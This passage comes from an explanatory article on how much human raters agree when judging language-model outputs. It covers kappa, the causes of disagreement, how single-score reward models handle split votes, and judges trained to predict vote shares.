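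Raw agreement can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If two raters each answer "yes" to 90 per cent of questions at random, they agree 82 per cent of the time, yet their kappa is zero. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) provides a milder example. It compared native speakers' answers with a language model's on whether translated lines of dialogue met particular criteria, such as using a polite level of speech. People and model agreed 75.4 per cent of the time, more often than the raters of research reports agreed with each other, but kappa was 0.40, slightly lower than for the reports. These figures imply a chance agreement rate of about 59 per cent, which would result if people and model each gave the same answer, say "yes", 71 per cent of the time. If the answers had been evenly divided, the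 same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.51.

### Correctness, tone and creative writing

People seem to agree more about subjects where claims can be checked. In the study of research reports, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement is 50 per cent in each subject, two raters picked the same report about 75 per cent of the time in law and 67 per cent in the arts. The gap is modest and doesn't cleanly separate correctness from taste, because raters judged the overall quality of each report. Two people could agree on every fact in a legal report and still disagree about whether it covered enough.

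Haznitrama and Oh come closer to comparing criteria, because they sorted theirs into three groups: the meaning of the original, its intent and tone, and its social and cultural fit, such as how formally one speaker should address another. The table shows how often people gave the same answers as the model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Language of the translation | Meaning (%) | Intent and tone (%) | Social and cultural fit (%) |
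|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 88.5 | 89.6 | 88.3 |
| Bengali | 84.4 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Indonesian | 75.9 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Korean | 72.5 | 72.7 | 78.9 |

Agreement declines from meaning to social fit for Bengali and Indonesian, hardly changes for Arabic, and rises for Korean, so the decline the paper reports holds only for the first two. Low agreement could also be due to the model rather than to differences between people. The raters saw the translation without the original, which makes it harder to judge whether the meaning is right than whether the tone is natural. These results are therefore weak evidence about tone in general, though they suggest that tone isn't always harder to agree on than meaning.

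For creative writing, three raters per pair are too few to tell a mild shared leaning from a real division of taste. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 25 raters per pair. It collected chatbot users' requests that have many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and more than half of them asked for creative content. For each of 50 requests, 25 people judged each of ten pairs of responses, saying which response was better and whether their preference was strong or weak, for a total of 12,500 choices. The paper also collected 18,750 ratings of single responses on a scale from 1 to 5, again with 25 raters per response.

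Jiang and colleagues measured how much people's answers varied using entropy, which was high for most pairs. For some pairs, each available answer got almost the same number of votes. Entropy somewhat overstates how much people disagree about which response is better, because it treats strong and weak preferences for the same response as different answers. If 13 people strongly preferred the first response and 12 weakly preferred it, the entropy would be about one bit, the same as if 13 strongly preferred the first and 12 strongly preferred the second.

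The researchers also used a second measure that avoids this problem. Under this measure, the people who favour the more popular response and half of those who see no difference count as agreeing, and the rest count as disagreeing. If 12 people favour one response, 8 favour the other and 5 see no difference, disagreement is 42 per cent.

Models matched people's judgements less well where people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues scored responses with 56 language models, based on the probability each model assigned to a response, and with six reward models and four models that acted as judges. They compared these scores with the average human rating of each response and with people's choices between responses. The correlation was substantially lower for the responses people disagreed about most, and it was also lower for responses that people rated about as highly as each other.

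They interpret this as a weakness of the models, but some of the fall would occur even with a perfect judge, because an average of 25 ratings contains some noise, which matters more when the responses are close in rating. If individual ratings vary by about one point, the average of 25 is typically off by 0.2. If the true averages of a set of responses vary by 0.5 points, a judge that knew them exactly would have a correlation of 0.93 with the measured averages. For a subset whose true averages vary by only 0.2 points, the same judge would have a correlation of 0.71. Comparing the models with a second group of 25 people could show how much of the fall comes from the models, since the correlation between the two groups' averages should fall too.

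### Rating one continuation and choosing between two

How much people appear to agree can depend on whether they rate one continuation at a time or choose between two. Three Korean speakers rated how meaningful Haznitrama and Oh's criteria were on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average ratings were 3.68, 3.23 and 2.40. A harsh rater and a lenient one will rarely give the same score, even if they would rank the criteria in the same order, but a rater's general severity doesn't affect a choice between two items.

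Asking raters to choose between continuations forces them to rank ones they may regard as equally good. In a pilot study for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional writers composed conversations on everyday matters, such as choosing a car or fixing a printer, and language models wrote alternative next turns. When asked which of two turns was more reasonable, raters struggled to rank one reasonable turn above another, because a turn either made sense at that point in the conversation or didn't. They found it much easier to judge whether a turn was valid.

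In the main study, the researchers therefore asked raters to judge, yes or no, whether the turn was reasonable. Raters also scored how closely it resembled the human writer's turn, on a five-point scale for content and a three-point scale for style. Five people rated each turn. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

The figure of a quarter is hard to compare with the 57.8 per cent of votes on research reports that were unanimous, because five people are less likely than three to be unanimous, and a five-point scale offers more ways to differ than a choice between two. If five people had voted on each pair of research reports, and the agreement between any two of them had stayed the same, they would have been unanimous on between 39 and 46 per cent of pairs.

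Subasic and colleagues included random replies and paraphrases of the human writer's own replies as a check, and the raters agreed most on these. They could thus apply the scales consistently when the answer was clear. A language model acting as a judge also did better on items that people agreed on. On a five-point scale, its agreement with the most common human score was 0.34 when only two of the five raters had given that score, and 0.63 when all five had.

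### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because some click without reading, because the instructions are unclear, or because the two continuations are almost equally good. They may also understand the task, read both continuations carefully, and still prefer different ones.

In the email example, raters might have to say which reply is "better", A ("it looks good to me") or C ("the totals in the table do not add up"). Those who take "better" to mean more polite will choose A, and those who take it to mean more useful will choose C. If the raters are evenly split, two picked at random will agree only half of the time, the same as by chance, even though every rater has applied a clear criterion correctly.

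A single round of votes can't separate settled differences in taste from noise. One way to tell them apart is to show each rater the same pair again after a delay, with the two continuations in swapped positions. If a pair splits raters 80 to 20, two different raters will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the split comes from settled differences in taste, almost every rater will repeat their earlier choice. If instead every rater has an 80 per cent chance of picking the more popular continuation each time, they will repeat their own choice only 68 per cent of the time.

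Repeating the question doesn't distinguish all four causes, but combining it with other tests does better.

| Cause of disagreement | Same rater, asked again | Pairs with an obvious answer | After clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often switches | Many errors | Little change |
| Unclear instructions | Usually repeats the choice | Few errors | Raters agree more |
| Nearly equal continuations | Often switches | Few errors | Little change |
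| Differing values | Usually repeats the choice | Few errors | Raters still differ, unless told what to value |

Lv and colleagues guarded against carelessness mainly by including pairs whose answers the researchers had already agreed on. These made up 5 per cent of every batch, and anyone who got fewer than 80 per cent of them right had to stop and retrain. Pairs that a rater finished in under three minutes went back for another judgement. The 80 per cent threshold is fairly lenient, so someone who clicked at random on 35 per cent of pairs and judged the rest perfectly would get 82.5 per cent right and pass. Two such raters would agree with each other 71 per cent of the time, even if one report in every pair were plainly better. The pairs with known answers can't rule out this much carelessness on their own, but it seems unlikely given the three-minute minimum, and it wouldn't explain why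 people agreed more about law than about the arts.

When considerations conflicted, the instructions also told raters to put a report that answered the question above one that was more useful in other ways, then to consider completeness, and then coherence. A rule like this probably raises the agreement rate, but part of that agreement comes from following the same rule, and two raters who follow it may still like different reports.

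Raters sometimes lack information rather than instructions. Haznitrama and Oh found that 18 to 43 per cent of their criteria, depending on the language, required knowledge of the original text, which the raters couldn't see. Raters marked 8 to 17 per cent of items "unsure". In three of the four languages, they agreed with the model much less on these items, so they often knew which judgements they couldn't make reliably.

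One likely cause of disagreement in the study of research reports is that the paired reports were close in quality. The researchers discarded reports with evident errors and kept only the two best for each question, because a choice between a good report and a bad one would teach a model little. The agreement rate is therefore a better measure of agreement on difficult pairs than on reports in general.

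They also ruled out ties, after finding in pilot studies that raters used them mostly on borderline pairs. Without ties, a roughly even split among 25 people could mean that they don't care which of two continuations they get, or that they care a great deal but disagree. Allowing ties, or using a scale of strong and weak preferences like the one in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguishes these cases.

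Differing values are the hardest cause of disagreement to establish. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) studied 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For each choice, they showed GPT-4o both answers and the one the user chose, and asked what preference could explain it. They grouped the thousands of suggestions and found that 21 categories covered most of them. Clarity appeared in 48 per cent of choices, thoroughness in 39 per cent, accuracy in 29 per cent and conciseness in 15 per cent. Humour and originality mattered more in the arts and humanities than in computing.

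The study doesn't show whether people with consistent tastes disagree because, for example, one values thoroughness and the other conciseness. It explains each choice separately and doesn't compare how different people judged the same pair. GPT-4o might also produce a plausible explanation for any choice. If a user had picked the longer answer by tossing a coin, the model could still have suggested that they valued thoroughness. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to explain other users' choices, and these people picked GPT-4o's explanation from a list more than 70 per cent of the time, but they too knew which answer had won. Asking for explanations of deliberately reversed choices would show how often GPT-4o gives reasons that users didn't have.

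### What a single score does with a split vote

The usual reward model gives each continuation one score. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption described earlier, the difference between two scores determines the predicted share of people who prefer the first continuation. When the training data contain every individual vote, the loss is lowest when this share matches the actual vote. An 80 to 20 vote therefore leads to a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and a 55 to 45 vote leads to a difference of about 0.20.

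Many datasets keep only the majority's choice, so a two-to-one vote and a unanimous vote become identical training examples. In both cases, the loss keeps falling however far the winner's score rises above the loser's. With few raters, the label may also differ from what most people prefer. If 55 per cent of people prefer one continuation, a panel of three will choose the other about 43 per cent of the time.

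A single score can record how large a majority is, but it cannot represent groups with different tastes. Suppose that 60 per cent of people like a short answer best, a medium one next and a long one least, while the other 40 per cent have the opposite order. The short answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it gets the highest score. If tuning favours this score strongly enough, the model will nearly always give the short answer, even though 40 per cent of people like it least.

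The scores can't match all three votes either. If short beats medium by 60 to 40 and medium beats long by 60 to 40, a single scale implies that short beats long by 69 to 31, but the real vote is again 60 to 40. The mismatch is worse when the majority's choices form a cycle, as with the three groups of writers described earlier. The best-fitting scores are then equal for all three options, which predicts an even vote on every pair, although each real vote is two to one.

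### Predicting the votes themselves

A model can predict what share of people would choose each continuation, instead of predicting a winner. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models that take a request and two responses and output the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer the second.

They tried two methods with the same total number of votes. In the first, the researchers collected ten votes on each of 5,000 requests and fine-tuned the model to state the resulting share. In the second, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 requests and used reinforcement learning. If y is 1 when the voter preferred the second response and 0 otherwise, and the model states a probability p, the reward is

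R = 1 − (p − y)²

One vote per pair is enough because of how this reward averages out. When a share a of people prefer the second response, the expected reward is

1 − (p − a)² − a(1 − a)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the reward is highest when p equals a, that is, when the answer matches how divided people are. If 70 per cent of people prefer the second response, the average reward is 0.79 for an answer of 0.7, 0.75 for 0.5, and 0.70 for 1. The model never gets two votes on the same pair, but it can learn from many similar pairs how often people disagree.

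The table shows the average squared difference between the stated share and the actual share of ten votes on new pairs. Both starting models had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained judge for a probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Rescaling the judge's token probabilities | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuning on ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 0.114 |
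| Reinforcement learning on one vote per pair | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best predictions, probably because it used ten times as many different requests. But with Gemma, a simple rescaling of the existing probabilities did almost as well. Even the best predictions were typically off by about 28 percentage points. Part of that error is noise in the votes, since a share based on ten votes can easily be off by 15 points.

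The trained judges also depended less on the order of the two responses. When the researchers swapped the order, the original Qwen model gave the same verdict 50 per cent of the time, and the version trained with reinforcement learning did so 90 per cent of the time. If a judge's verdicts change with the order, they may look like evidence that people disagree when they only reflect the position of the responses.

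Li and colleagues generated all of these votes by telling a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer as a series of imaginary people. The trained judges therefore learned how these imaginary people vote. Chatbots in such roles can be a poor guide to how much real people vary. GPT-4o's survey answers, for example, barely varied.

Li and colleagues also tested their judges on about 1,000 pairs that three human experts had each assessed. The Gemma judge trained with reinforcement learning matched the human majority 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for GPT-4. This shows that training on simulated votes can help a judge predict which response people favour. But the test only checked whether a judge picked the majority's choice, so one that predicted a 51 to 49 split would have scored the same as one that predicted unanimity.
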